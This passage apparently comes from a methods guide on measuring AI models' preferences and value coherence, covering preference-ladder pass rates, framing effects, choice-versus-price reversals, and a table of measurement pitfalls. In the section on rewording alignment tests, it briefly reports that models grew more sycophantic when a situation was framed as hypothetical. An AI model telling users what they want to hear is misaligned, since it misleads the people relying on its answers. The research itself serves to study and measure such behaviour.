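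The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was only 59.5%, although 15 of them picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time when they compared the steps directly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated how coherent models' values are. Reasoning raised the pass rate of all three GPT-5.4 models, and the smallest model's rate rose from 25.3% to 58.2%. However, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

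The pass rate understates how coherent the models are, because a single dip at any of the ladder's six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that the model went the wrong way on only about one step in twelve.

Saturation creates the opposite problem. A model that prefers an alternative to every step of the ladder can produce a flat line, which passes without showing that the model detected any improvement. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose curves were notably flat. It had the highest pass rate (80.1%, with reasoning) but also the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically significant upward trend (58.0%).

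Some of the dips may also be framing effects. In an example from the website for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between saving one alligator and giving a person ten minutes of happiness. The model became less likely to choose the happiness when the happiness improved from "mild, low-key" to ordinary. The ordinary version is the short original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", while the other steps have longer and more vivid descriptions. A tester could separate the two causes by writing each step in several equivalent wordings. This would also show how many steps of real improvement it takes to outweigh a change of wording, which would be very useful for measuring a value's strength.

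### When choices and prices disagree

A model can choose one option and put a higher price on the other. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s. They used pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. People often chose the safer gamble but asked for more money to sell the riskier one.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate conversations, each model chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and named a selling price for each gamble. If c is the share of answers choosing the safer gamble and v is the chance that the safer gamble is priced higher than the other, choices and prices disagree at a rate of c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v. A model that chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time but prices it higher only 40% of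 the time has a disagreement rate of 58%.

At the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices disagreed in 48.4% of cases on average. The model chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of cases, and did the reverse in only 9.5%. Because the disagreements mostly went one way, chance does not explain them, even though two unrelated random answers would disagree 50% of the time. At the highest reasoning settings, the models still disagreed with themselves in 30.7% of cases. They rarely did so when one gamble was clearly better, so they could compare gambles when there was nothing to trade off.

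The experiment used gambles, not contested issues, and "Which would you choose?" is not strictly equivalent to "What would you sell it for?" But the result suggests that one value could look stronger than another when measured by choices and weaker when measured by selling prices. Testers who want a price should therefore infer it from repeated choices, as *Cash or Comfort?* does, rather than ask the model to name one.

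### Which rewordings move alignment tests

In a small 2026 project, researchers studied which kinds of rewording most affect tests of models' honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested 14 models with 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting to changes of tone. They found no clear trend for deeper changes to have larger effects or for more capable models to be steadier, though they had expected both.

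The only consistent result was that presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, though that trend depended largely on a few weak Llama models. Calling a situation hypothetical may also change what is at stake, so the two versions may not be equivalent. Pradhan and colleagues found that hypothetical questions also changed how models handled public policy. Grok's replies moved closer to its own position, while the replies of Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse were little influenced by either the model's position or the user's.

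The project could easily have missed other effects. It used only two or three base prompts per test and four answers per variation, so a yes-or-no score could change only in steps of 25 percentage points for each prompt. Many scores also started near 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction. On the sycophancy test, rewording still changed nearly every model's score by more than repeating the same prompt did, but the direction varied by model. A few standard rewordings therefore may not reveal every model's weak points.

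### How the procedure goes wrong

Most failures show up in the data if the tester keeps the answers separate by frame, order and label. Random answers are the hardest to detect because they look like genuine choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* accounts for them by estimating a rate of random lapses along with the preferences. A simpler check is to include a few questions with an obvious answer.

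| Problem | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a position or letter | An even split overall, but nearly all one way in each order or labelling | Calculate log-odds separately for each order and labelling |
| Saturation | Only a handful of contrary answers, and a margin that keeps growing as the sample does | Collect more answers, use ratings, or make the favoured option less attractive |
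| Stray answers | Mistakes on questions with an obvious answer, and no issue above a certain log-odds | Estimate the lapse rate and allow for it |
| The versions are not equivalent | Raters spot a difference, or the shift disappears when both versions state every fact | Rewrite the pair |
| A frame changes whether the model answers | More refusals or neutral answers in one version | Report them separately |
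| A frame backfires | Both frames move the answer the same way from the unframed question | Report each frame's shift separately |
| Opposite shifts cancel out | An average near zero with a wide spread between issues | Report the spread as well as the average |
| The measure of strength is circular | It predicts resistance to the original frames but not to new ones | Measure strength in a fixed wording |
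| The model recognises a famous problem | A different result on invented scenarios with the same structure | Rely on the invented ones |
| The developer changes the model | The final run of the unchanged question differs from the first | Discard or repeat the affected answers |
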